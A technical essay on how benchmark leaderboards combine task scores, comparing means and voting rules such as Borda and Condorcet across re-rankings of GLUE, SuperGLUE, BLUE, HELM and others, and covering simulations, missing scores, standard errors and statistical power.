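On OpenML, where accuracy trades off against two measures of time, the restrictions almost never hold and half the datasets have no consistent ranking. When the majorities don't form a ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a system that beats all others. If there is none, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it, and choosing within the group by the priorities of the application. This group is smaller than the full list of systems on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without a single winner.

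Gordienko and colleagues prove guarantees only for the first step. They don't prove that the final ranking across datasets is independent of irrelevant systems. A consistent ranking may also change when the questions change. When they redrew the MMLU questions at random, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

### BLUE's datasets as voters

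BLUE has only one metric per dataset, so the datasets must be the voters. The next table ranks the six fully scored systems using the task scores Peng and colleagues published. The last row compares each system with the one to its right.

| | Base (P+M) | Base (P) | Large (P) | BioBERT | Large (P+M) | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten scores | 82.34 | 82.18 | 81.46 | 80.46 | 79.20 | 74.79 |
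| Rank sum | 21 | 25 | 32 | 38.5 | 44.5 | 49 |
| Borda points | 39 | 35 | 28 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 11 |
| Datasets won against the next system | 6–4 | 6–4 | 7–3 | 6–4 | 5–5 | – |

Borda and majority comparison both give the same order as the mean, except that the last two systems tie under majority comparison. Replacing the mistaken recall figures for ShARe/CLEFE with the true F1 scores changes four rank sums but not the Borda order.

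The datasets produce no Condorcet cycle either, although they satisfy none of the three restrictions. Among Base (P+M), Base (P) and Large (P), each system is last on some dataset and in the middle on another, so the rankings are neither single-peaked nor group-separable. The datasets also disagree about far more than one pair of systems, which violates the third restriction. Failing the restrictions is therefore no evidence that a benchmark has contradictory majorities.

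Base (P+M)'s first place looks more secure under Borda, which uses ranks, than under the mean. It stays first under Borda no matter which dataset one drops, while dropping any one of four datasets puts Base (P) first under the mean. BIOSSES, which has 20 test pairs, can't produce a large gap under Borda because a 2.3-point difference there counts as one place.

But ranks can also magnify small differences. On MedSTS, Base (P+M) scores 0.3 points more than Base (P) but ranks 2.5 places higher, because Large (P) lies between them and BioBERT ties with Base (P). On DDI, a gap of 1.3 points makes a difference of three places. Without those two datasets, Base (P) would come first, by a rank sum of 16.5 to 18. On BIOSSES, by contrast, Large (P+M) would need another 7.6 points to catch BioBERT and gain even one place. Borda doesn't require anyone to choose an exchange rate between metrics, but the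 spacing of the other systems' scores still determines one.

The tie at the bottom shows how much information majority comparison discards. Large (P+M) and ELMo each win five datasets, but ELMo's wins are by 0.1 to 2.6 points and total 5.8, while Large (P+M)'s are by 2.7 to 14.9 points and total 49.9. Large (P+M) would still be well ahead even if a point of Pearson correlation were worth only a fifth of a point of F1 or accuracy. Someone who doubts that the metrics are exactly comparable can still accept that rough comparison, but a purely ordinal rule can't use it.

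Borda can also be manipulated by submitting near copies of a model. Suppose the developers of Base (P) also submitted a version that was very slightly worse on every dataset. Base (P) would beat the copy ten times and Base (P+M) would beat it six times, so the two leaders would tie at 45 points. With two such copies, Base (P) would lead by 55 to 51 without having improved on anything. The majority comparison between the two leaders would stay at 6–4, and their means wouldn't change. Near copies may also be submitted without any intent to manipulate the ranking. The 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, and many were close variants of one another.

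## What changes when published leaderboards are re-ranked

The reversals described so far involve short lists, such as GLUE's 17 baselines and BLUE's six models. Several groups have re-ranked longer published leaderboards by keeping the task scores and changing either the set of tasks or the rule for combining them.

### Counting only some of the tasks

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues kept SuperGLUE's plain mean but varied which of its eight tasks were included. They used the task scores of 55 models, mostly Transformer variants, from an earlier study. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

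They also compared the ranking on each single task with the overall ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation. If two rankings of $L$ systems put $d$ pairs in opposite orders, this correlation is

$$\tau = 1-\frac{4d}{L(L-1)}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Comparing each SuperGLUE task's ranking with the full benchmark's gave an average of 0.648 over the eight tasks, which means that a typical task puts about 18% of model pairs in the opposite order from the full benchmark. Each task probably disagrees more with the other seven, because its own score makes up an eighth of the overall score.

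The next table shows some of their results for a smaller group of architectures.

| Tasks counted | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Switch | Mixture of experts | Adaptive softmax |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | Universal | Switch | Adaptive softmax |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | Mixture of experts | Switch | Vanilla |
| BoolQ and CB (yes/no questions, entailment) | Adaptive softmax | Vanilla | Mixture of experts |
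| MultiRC and WSC (reading comprehension, pronouns) | Switch | Universal | Adaptive softmax |

A single swap between two nearly equal models creates a new order, so the count of 60 different orders is weaker evidence of how much the choice of tasks matters than the six different winners. The choice of tasks decided which of the good models won, but it didn't bring the weak ones to the top. On four-task subsets, 49 of the 55 models never came first. In the smaller group, three architectures never reached the top five on any of the combinations that Dehghani and colleagues list.

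Dehghani and colleagues found similar disagreement on other benchmarks. They tested 32 image models on the 19 tasks of VTAB, a computer-vision benchmark, and 12 different models came first on at least one task. The correlation between scores on a single task and the overall score averaged about 0.60, and was negative for some tasks. For seven methods of learning to play Atari games from recorded data, the average correlation between scores on a single game and the overall score was about 0.49.

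On Long Range Arena, which compares Transformers built for long inputs, the overall winner was BigBird (a 2020 model, unrelated to the GLUE system of that name). BigBird came first on none of the five tasks in the re-ranking, so a practitioner with only one of those tasks to solve would have done better with another model. It also lost first place when either the nested-list task or the task of tracing paths through an image was dropped.

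Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google made a smaller change of this kind in their 2018 paper introducing BERT, leaving WNLI out of their GLUE average because of problems with the dataset. They reported an average of 82.1 for their larger model, whose official GLUE score was 80.5. Their official submission scored 65.1 on WNLI by giving every item the same answer, so removing that task alone would raise the official score by 1.9 points to 82.4. The published average is slightly lower because it also uses only one metric each for MRPC, QQP and STS-B and counts MNLI's two test sets separately.

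Devlin and colleagues wrote that they excluded WNLI to be fair to OpenAI's GPT, and the exclusion did help GPT more than BERT. GPT's average rose from 72.8 to 75.1, which cut BERT's lead from 7.7 points to 7.0. The order stayed the same, but anyone who compares BERT's 82.1 average in the paper with another system's official score will overrate BERT by 1.6 points.

### Did another mean put humans first?

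By 2021, systems had passed the human scores on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Microsoft announced that an ensemble of its DeBERTa models scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for humans. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9. Shavrina and Malykh recomputed the leaderboards of May 2021 with geometric and harmonic means. Both means moved humans to first place, from 16th on GLUE and third on SuperGLUE. They concluded that systems hadn't yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

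Their table of SuperGLUE scores has ten columns, eight for the tasks in the official score and two for diagnostic sets that Wang and colleagues deliberately left out of it. AX-b comes from GLUE, and AX-g tests for gender bias in interpreting pronouns. The next table repeats the calculation with and without the diagnostic sets. T5 is a Google model, and "T5 + Meena" is a later entry based on it.

| | Humans | DeBERTa | T5 + Meena | T5 |
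|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.65 | 96.7 | 95.35 |
| COPA | 100 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | 75.65 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | 93.85 | 93.75 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| WSC | 100 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| AX-b (diagnostic) | 76.6 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| AX-g (diagnostic) | 99.5 | 93.55 | 89.35 | 92.3 |
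| Arithmetic mean of the eight tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Geometric mean of the eight tasks | 89.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Harmonic mean of the eight tasks | 88.3 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of all ten columns | 89.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Geometric mean of all ten columns | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

On all ten columns, humans come first even by the arithmetic mean. On the eight official tasks, they come third by the arithmetic and geometric means and fourth by the harmonic mean. The added columns therefore cause the reversal. On the eight tasks, DeBERTa's lead over humans grows from 0.5 points under the arithmetic mean to 0.8 under the geometric and 1.2 under the harmonic, because the latter two penalise low scores and humans score only 66.85 on MultiRC, their lowest result.

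Shavrina and Malykh also report that two lower-ranked systems, PAI ALBERT and NEZHA-Plus, swap places under the geometric mean. The swap has the same cause, since NEZHA-Plus stays ahead on the eight tasks, by 86.2 to 85.6.

Another problem with GLUE is that the human row and the system rows cover different columns. Shavrina and Malykh list MNLI's two test sets separately, which makes ten columns without the diagnostic set and eleven with it. The published human figure of 86.91 is exactly the geometric mean of the ten human scores, so it doesn't include a diagnostic score.

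DeBERTa's published figure of 86.25 must include its score on the diagnostic set as well as its scores in the other ten columns. The main table omits its RTE and WNLI scores, but its official average of 90.8 implies that the two add up to about 188. The geometric mean of the ten scores is then about 90.5, and it would take an eleventh score of about 53 to lower that to 86.25. The same calculation for T5 also gives a diagnostic score of about 53.

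| GLUE | Humans | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, as published | 86.91 | 86.25 |
| Ten columns for both | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Eleven columns for both, with 80 as the human diagnostic score | 86.25 | 86.25 |

When both rows have the same ten columns, DeBERTa leads by 3.6 points. The last row uses 0.80 for the missing human result, which Wang and colleagues measured by having six language researchers label 50 sentence pairs from the diagnostic set. Humans and DeBERTa then tie. With the mismatched columns, humans would lead 87.6 to 87.5 even under the arithmetic mean.

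In Shavrina and Malykh's tables, humans still led DeBERTa by about ten points on AX-b and six on AX-g. Someone who thinks the abilities these tests measure are part of language understanding can argue for adding them to the total. That argument concerns which tasks to include, and it would apply whichever mean is used.

Whether humans rank above DeBERTa also depends on which tasks are included. Humans beat DeBERTa on five of the eight official tasks and lose on three. Without MultiRC, they would come first by the plain mean, with 93.1 to DeBERTa's 92.3.

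On two multilingual benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE, the new means left the order unchanged. XGLUE had only two systems to compare on its main tasks, and they were four points apart. The human row on XTREME is again incomplete, with no score for sentence retrieval, but people averaged 93.3 on the other three categories and the best system averaged 79.0, a gap too large for the omission to matter.

### Eight voting rules on the same leaderboards

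Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE, 22 on SuperGLUE and seven on VALUE, a video-and-language benchmark, using eight voting rules in place of the mean.

| Rule | What decides the order |
|---|---|
| Plurality | the number of tasks on which a system comes first |
| Borda | points for each system beaten on each task |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on |
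| Threshold | the fewest last places, with the next-lowest places to break ties |
| Baldwin | repeated removal of the system with the lowest Borda score |
| Condorcet | a majority of tasks against every other system |
| Copeland | the number of systems beaten by majority, minus the number lost to |
| Minimax | the smallest worst defeat in the majority comparisons |

First place differed from the ranking by mean score under two of the eight rules on GLUE, seven on SuperGLUE and three on VALUE. On SuperGLUE, the Condorcet rule produced no winner, and Minimax tied humans with the leading system, ERNIE. Copeland, Plurality and Dowdall put humans first. On GLUE, humans rose from 15th to second under Plurality and Dowdall.

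Human baselines gain so much because human scores are uneven across tasks. Under rules that reward first places, people benefit from the tasks they do best on, and how far they fall behind on the others doesn't matter. They score nine points below DeBERTa on MultiRC, which hurts them a lot under the mean but counts as only one lost task under majority comparison.

The three changes on VALUE come instead from a new entrant, humans. Humans have no score on some of its 11 tasks. Only Copeland, Minimax and the Condorcet rule can rank a system with missing scores, and all three chose humans as the winner. When Rofin and colleagues removed the human row and applied all the rules to the same systems, the rules agreed on the top three, apart from ties.

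Rofin and colleagues also ranked systems by geometric mean, and their results support the recalculation above. The top seven were the same as with the arithmetic mean on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and humans stayed fourth on SuperGLUE.

They also report low Kendall correlations between the rules and the mean, and conclude that the full orders differ even where the top systems agree. At least one of these correlations can't be right. They give 0.24 for Borda and the mean on SuperGLUE, but also report that the two rules have the same top five and the same bottom seven of the 22 systems. Even if the order were completely reversed within the top five, the bottom seven and the ten systems between them, only 10 + 21 + 45 = 76 of the 231 pairs would be in opposite orders, so the correlation can't be below 0.34. The changes of winner are better evidence than these correlations.

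Two other experiments show drawbacks of the voting rules. In the first, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the first two. On GLUE, the order changed about eight times per run under Borda and nine under Dowdall, but only about three times under Copeland and Minimax. It never changed under the arithmetic or geometric mean. The second experiment counted ties. Plurality left 25 of GLUE's 30 systems tied with at least one other, and Minimax left 21.

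They also found that ten of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE could become a Condorcet winner if someone chose the task weights to suit them. T5, for example, wins if BoolQ accuracy and the share of MultiRC questions answered perfectly each get half the weight. Choosing the weights, like choosing a subset of tasks, can therefore put many different systems first, but no choice of weights makes any of the other 12 systems win.

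Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct ranking to check any of these rules against. A re-ranking can show how strongly a system's position depends on the choice of rule, but not that the new order is better than the old one. Shavrina and Malykh would have needed a separate argument for their means even if their columns had matched.

### Re-rankings from 2025 and 2026

The largest change in a recent re-ranking comes from scoring each model only by its worst result. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that a mean can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.95 on fluency, 0.88 on coherence and 0.41 on factual accuracy. Its mean is 0.79, but a fluent and coherent answer is little use if it's false. When one failure makes the other scores meaningless, they recommend using the minimum, which here is 0.41.

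They treat the minimum as one end of a family of rules. If $s_{(1)}$ is a model's highest score and $s_{(n)}$ its lowest, the overall score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,s_{(i)}, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum. Gilda and Gilda want benchmark organisers to state which weights they use and why, but don't claim that the minimum is always right.

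Applying both rules to two public HELM leaderboards produced different rankings. On HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five tests, four of the top five models stayed in the top five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to 12th because it scored only 0.28 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tests, one model moved 21 places, and no model was in the top five under both rules.

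The HELM Lite result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its tests use different metrics. Translation is scored with BLEU, which is low even for good translations because they can use different words from the reference. Gilda and Gilda give 0.26 as the typical weakest score on HELM Lite, while top models reach 0.97 on a multiple-choice science test. If translation is the lowest score for nearly every model, ranking by the minimum is nearly the same as ranking by translation alone. Ranking by the minimum therefore requires comparable scales at least as much as ranking by the mean does, because the scales determine which task counts.

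Rankings can be very stable when the scores are comparable and the change of rule is less extreme. *ATLAS* (2026) tests how well language models handle long texts and combines three category scores with a harmonic mean. For its 26 models, switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean gave rank correlations of at least 0.995 and moved no model by more than three places. The overall scores change much more. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* gives 50.6, apparently an error).

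*DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models by how often a judge prefers the data dashboards they build. Ranking by average win rate gave the same order as two statistical methods that estimate each model's strength from the same comparisons. Removing one topic at a time moved no model by more than two places, and at most two of the 28 pairs changed order. Every comparison is a preference between two dashboards, so *DashArena* doesn't have to combine different metrics.

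Changing the test material tends to matter more than changing the formula. *RankShift* (2026) studied systems that convert images of documents into text and varied three aspects of the evaluation, including page layout and the metric, of which the metric mattered least. Rankings under three metrics had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.78, so about 11% of pairs of systems changed order. The leader still changed, with dots.ocr first on edit distance, which counts the characters that need correcting, and Youtu-Parsing rising from fourth to first on two metrics based on matching words and phrases.

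*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted test items from many benchmarks by subject and skill, and compared 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean items. The models' ranking varied substantially between categories and also changed with the proportion of each category in the mix. Every leaderboard that pools items from several sources uses fixed proportions of this kind, which are often unstated.

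The prompts given to models can have a similar effect. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) used different prompts to recompute the Borda ranking of MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors. Each of six models could reach or approach first place if it had its best prompt and its competitors had their worst. No organiser would choose such an extreme setup. When a model had its best prompt and the others kept their reported scores, the larger models moved far less, so most of the instability came from giving the competitors bad prompts.

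These studies differ too much in their tasks and models to compare precisely. But together with the SuperGLUE recalculation, they suggest that the choice between arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means usually matters less at the top of a leaderboard than the choice of tasks. GLUE's 2018 baselines, some of which scored near zero on CoLA, are an exception. Rules that discard most of the scores, such as Plurality or the minimum, can change the order much more.

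### How many scores must change to reach first place

For each model on a leaderboard, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* finds the smallest number of task scores that would have to be replaced with perfect ones to put the model first. This simulates a developer training on the test data. The next table gives the median of that number over all models in the paper's two collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

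| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under the mean, the best strategy for catching the leader is to pick the tasks with the most room for improvement until the total gain covers the gap. A model that scores 40 on a hard subject would gain 60 points from a perfect score, which can offset small deficits on many other subjects. Under the mean win rate, a perfect score on a task can only move a model past the competitors that were ahead of it on that task, so large gains on a few tasks aren't enough.

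The medians include many weak models that would need a lot of help under any rule. For models already near the top, the differences between rules are less clear. On MMLU, only three of the 22 models (14%) could reach first place under the mean with perfect scores on at most five subjects, compared with one (5%) under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are 0.98% under the mean and 0.49% under the mean win rate, and pairwise majority does slightly better than either, at 0.33%.

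The test also overstates how easy cheating is, because it assumes that training on a task always produces a perfect score on that task and never lowers scores on the others. It covers only one kind of manipulation. A developer can still raise a model's position under both the mean win rate and Borda by submitting near copies of it.

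## Simulations, perturbations and the size of chance differences

Re-ranking a leaderboard can't show which rule is right, because nobody knows the true order of the systems on it. Researchers can instead simulate scores from an order they have chosen. They can also change a real benchmark in a way that shouldn't matter and see how much the ranking changes. Separately, part of a lead may be due to chance, and how much depends on the test items and on variation between runs.

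### Twenty simulated systems

Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks with 20 test items each. System $n$'s score on an item is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, centred at $\varphi n$. The parameter $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the true gap between neighbouring systems, so system 20 is the best and system 1 the worst. Each draw has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so when $\varphi$ is small, two systems' scores on a single item are often in the wrong order.

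They compared the mean with two forms of the Borda count. One-level Borda ranks the systems on each of the 400 items and adds up the ranks. Two-level Borda first uses the item ranks to rank the systems within each task, then applies Borda again to the 20 task rankings. To test these rules, they reversed some tasks by centring system $n$'s scores at $-n$. The table shows how many tasks had to be reversed before more than 75% of system pairs were in the wrong order, at three values of $\varphi$ from smallest to largest.

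| Rule | Small $\varphi$ | Medium $\varphi$ | Large $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One-level Borda | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Two-level Borda | 10 | 11 | 11 |

Once more than half the tasks are reversed, most of the evidence supports the wrong order. No rule that treats all tasks alike could therefore do much better than two-level Borda.

But the set-up favours ranks, because the reversed tasks also have a larger scale. Neighbouring systems are $\varphi$ apart on an honest task and 1 apart on a reversed one. With $c$ reversed tasks, the expected gap between neighbours in the mean is

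$$\frac{(20-c)\,\varphi-c}{20}$$

This is negative once $c$ exceeds $20\varphi/(1+\varphi)$. Two reversed tasks are enough when $\varphi$ is 0.1 and five when it is 0.3, close to the published results. When $\varphi$ is 1, all tasks have the same scale and the mean does not fail until half of them are reversed, as with two-level Borda. Apart from noise, the same would be true at any $\varphi$ if the reversed scores were centred at $-\varphi n$. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that tasks with widely spread scores dominate a mean, as CoLA does in GLUE.

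The simulation also assumes that all tasks without faults have the same true ranking of systems, so a task with a different ranking must be faulty. In a real benchmark, one system may be better at grammar and another at paraphrase, and a rule that overrides the task that differs from the majority may discard useful information.

In a second test, Colombo and colleagues multiplied one task's scores by a positive factor. This can't affect Borda, but they report that doubling the scores gave the mean an error above 90%, and that a factor of 7 did the same at larger $\varphi$. These figures don't follow from the set-up they describe, because multiplying an unreversed task's scores by a positive number keeps the systems in the right expected order. Even a huge factor would only make the overall ranking match that task's ranking, which gets about 12% of pairs wrong when $\varphi$ is 0.1. The figures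 would make sense if the rescaled task was also reversed. At $\varphi=0.1$, the 19 unreversed tasks add 1.9 to the gap between neighbours in the total, and a doubled reversed task subtracts 2.

On real leaderboards, the two rules differed much less. Colombo and colleagues compared Borda with the mean for 105 systems on GLUE, 24 on SuperGLUE and 15 on the multilingual benchmark XTREME. The Kendall correlations between the two rankings were 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82, so about 4% of the pairs of systems on GLUE changed order. The winner stayed the same on all three benchmarks, and so did the top four on GLUE. The largest change they list is on XTREME, where the system PolyGlot fell from third to sixth.

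The rules disagreed far more when Colombo and colleagues ranked text-generation systems by many automatic metrics, some of which have no upper limit. Across nine datasets, the correlation between the mean and two-level Borda ranged from 0.01 to 0.52. The choice between scores and ranks thus matters most when the metrics have very different scales, whereas GLUE's leading systems all score between about 70 and 100.

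They also ranked the systems on random subsets of tasks. The subset rankings stayed closer to the full ranking when they used Borda than when they used the mean. This is evidence that Borda is more stable, but not that it is more accurate, since an alphabetical ranking would stay the same on every subset.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Zhang and Hardt asked how far one can move a benchmark's ranking without changing the order of systems on any task. They expected the answer to depend on how much the tasks disagree, which they call diversity. If $R_i$ is the sum of system $i$'s ranks over $n$ tasks, $\bar R$ is the average of these sums and $L$ is the number of systems, diversity is

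$$D=1-\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{n^2(L^3-L)}$$

When all tasks give the same ranking, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and $D$ is 0. When the rankings are unrelated, the sums are nearly equal and $D$ is close to 1.

For benchmarks that average scores, the change replaces some of a task's correct labels with random ones. Suppose a system scores $s_t$ on task $t$ with the original labels and $p_t$ against random labels. If a share $\alpha_t$ of the labels stays intact, its expected score becomes $\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)p_t$. The second term is the same for every system, so it can't affect the order, and adding label noise is equivalent to giving the task a weight of $\alpha_t$. For F1 this is only approximate, because the score against random labels depends on how many items a system labels positive. Zhang and Hardt searched for the shares that changed the overall ranking most,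 and allowed $\alpha_t$ to fall to 0.01 or lower.

| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| OpenLLM (six tasks) | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Across seven real benchmarks and three artificial ones, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and at 0.77 with the largest move. One artificial benchmark splits ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into 20 random parts that all test the same skill, and its ranking hardly changed.

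The large moves are worst cases, because one task may count a hundred times as much as another. No organiser would choose such weights, and a task with 99% random labels has lost most of its information even if its expected ranking is unchanged. The results for OpenLLM are still worrying when every task keeps at least half its labels, so that no task counts more than twice as much as another. Under that limit, 13% of the pairs changed order and one model moved 45 places.

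Zhang and Hardt used a different test for 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate. They took the top 20% of the models and searched for a set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that top group. More diverse benchmarks were again less stable, though the correlations were lower, at 0.61 for reversed pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved across at least half the possible range. However, seven of the 11 list only 26 models, so their top group has about five models and a move of two places covers half the range.

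These results don't show whether scores or ranks are more stable, because each kind of benchmark was tested with the change that can alter its ranking. Adding a model can't reorder the others under a mean, and label noise that keeps each task's order can't affect a win rate.

Part of the trade-off also follows from logic. If every task ranks the models in the same order, neither reweighting the tasks nor adding models can reverse the order of any two. Once the task rankings differ, the overall order has to depend on how much weight each task gets. An organiser who wants to measure several abilities can't avoid this by choosing a better formula.

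The group's software package, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), computes both measures for any benchmark. Diversity depends on the models as well as the tasks, so its values are hard to compare across leaderboards. The rank sums of BLUE's six fully scored systems give a diversity of 0.66, four times GLUE's. This may be only because BLUE compares six similar systems, while GLUE's 87 range from very weak to very strong.

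### Missing task scores

Both kinds of ranking get harder when some systems lack results. GLUE avoids the problem by refusing incomplete entries, but running every model on every task of a large benchmark can cost too much, and outsiders can't test private models. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of averaging only the available scores by deleting 18 of the 40 scores that ten systems had on XTREME's four categories. The last two columns below give the results of averaging and of their own method, with each system's place in brackets.

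| System | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Retrieval | Mean of available scores | Sum of expected ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | – | 76.3 | 93.7 | 86.8 (3) | 10.6 (1) |
| M1 | 90.1 | – | 75.0 | – | 82.6 (8) | 20.4 (4) |
| M2 | 89.3 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 83.1 (6) | 20.3 (3) |
| M3 | 89.0 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 93.3 | 83.1 (6) | 19.3 (2) |
| M4 | 88.3 | – | – | – | 88.3 (2) | 23.4 (7) |
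| M5 | – | – | – | – | – | 22.0 (6) |
| M6 | 87.9 | 75.6 | – | 91.9 | 85.1 (4) | 26.6 (9) |
| M7 | – | – | – | 92.6 | 92.6 (1) | 21.2 (5) |
| M8 | – | 75.4 | – | – | 75.4 (9) | 23.8 (8) |
| M9 | 88.2 | 74.6 | – | 89.0 | 83.9 (5) | 32.3 (10) |

M7 ranks first by average, although its only score is for retrieval, where it places third. The models all score around 90 on retrieval, and M7 has no results from the harder categories to lower its average. M0 beats M7 on retrieval and M4 on classification, but ranks below both because its average also includes a question answering score.

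Himmi and colleagues use ranks instead. For each task, they average over every complete ranking of the systems that agrees with the known results. For example, if A beat B but C has no score, C could come first, second or third. A system that came $r$-th of the $k$ scored systems gets an expected rank of $r(L+1)/(k+1)$, where $L$ is the total number of systems, and a system without a score gets the middle rank, $(L+1)/2$. The Borda count then adds up each system's expected ranks across tasks.

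This puts M0 first, but it puts M5, which has no results, in sixth place. A developer can exploit the middle rank by withholding bad results. For example, M6 came last in classification and would rise from ninth place to seventh without that score.

Himmi and colleagues deleted random scores from four benchmarks and compared each method's new ranking with its ranking on the full data. When roughly 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, their method's Kendall correlation was more than 0.10 higher than the mean's. On GLUE, the two methods picked the same winner in only 10% of these trials. Real scores are rarely missing at random, because developers are most likely to skip tasks that are expensive or that their systems do badly on, so the method's advantage could be smaller in practice.

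### The standard error of a macro-average

Even with complete scores, a different sample of test items would give slightly different results. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies between samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. Under this assumption, an accuracy of $p$ on $N$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$.

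His formulas cover one test at a time, but they are easy to extend to a macro-average. Different tasks have different test items, so their sampling errors are independent and the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its standard error by $n$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{SE}(s_t)^2}$$

At 95% accuracy, WNLI's 146 items give a standard error of 1.8 points. WNLI counts for one ninth of GLUE's overall score, so its sampling error alone gives that score a standard error of 0.2 points and a 95% interval of 0.4 points either way. In May 2021, the top two systems scored 90.8 and 90.7, according to Shavrina and Malykh, and the sixth scored 90.3.

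The next table shows the calculation for all nine tasks, using scores typical of the top systems at that time. The accuracies are the best results of May 2020, collected by Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The two correlations are those of DeBERTa, the leader in May 2021. For simplicity, the table uses only accuracy for MRPC and QQP.

| Task | Test items | Score | Standard error | Share of the total's variance |
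|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,063 | 71.5 | 2.4 | 55% |
| WNLI | 146 | 94.5 | 1.9 | 35% |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0 | 0.7 | 4% |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7 | 0.5 | 2% |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2 | 0.4 | 1% |
| STS-B | 1,379 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 1% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| MNLI | 19,643 | 91.5 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0 | 0.05 | 0.02% |

The overall score has a standard error of 0.36 points, so its 95% interval extends 0.7 points either way. CoLA contributes most to this uncertainty, even though it has seven times as many items as WNLI, because it is scored by Matthews correlation. If 70% of the sentences are acceptable and the system labels the same share of all sentences acceptable, the correlation is $1-e/0.42$, where $e$ is the share of wrong answers. Each mistake therefore lowers the score 2.4 times as much as it would under accuracy.

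Equal weights make the overall score less precise. Weighting the tasks by their number of test items would reduce the standard error to about 0.04, but QQP would dominate the score.

### How large a lead has to be

Because two systems often miss the same items, Miller recommends computing the standard error of a lead from the differences on individual questions. If both systems have the same standard error and their results on individual questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then

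$$\mathrm{SE}(S_A-S_B)=\mathrm{SE}(S)\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.5$ on every task, the standard error of the difference is again 0.36. $\rho$ would have to be about 0.99 for GLUE's 0.1-point lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The task scores in Shavrina and Malykh's table show how fragile DeBERTa's lead was. The runner-up, MacALBERT + DKM, was ahead by a total of 0.5 points on the seven tasks other than RTE and WNLI. DeBERTa's first place therefore came from RTE and WNLI, where the official averages imply a combined lead of about 1.4 points, equivalent to two more right answers on WNLI.

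Statistical power is the probability that a significance test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best system that could be detected with 80% power on each of GLUE's accuracy tasks. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. To predict how often two systems would disagree, they fitted a regression to the answers of ten strong models. They compared these minimum improvements with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

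| Task | Smallest detectable gain | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.68 | 1.29 |
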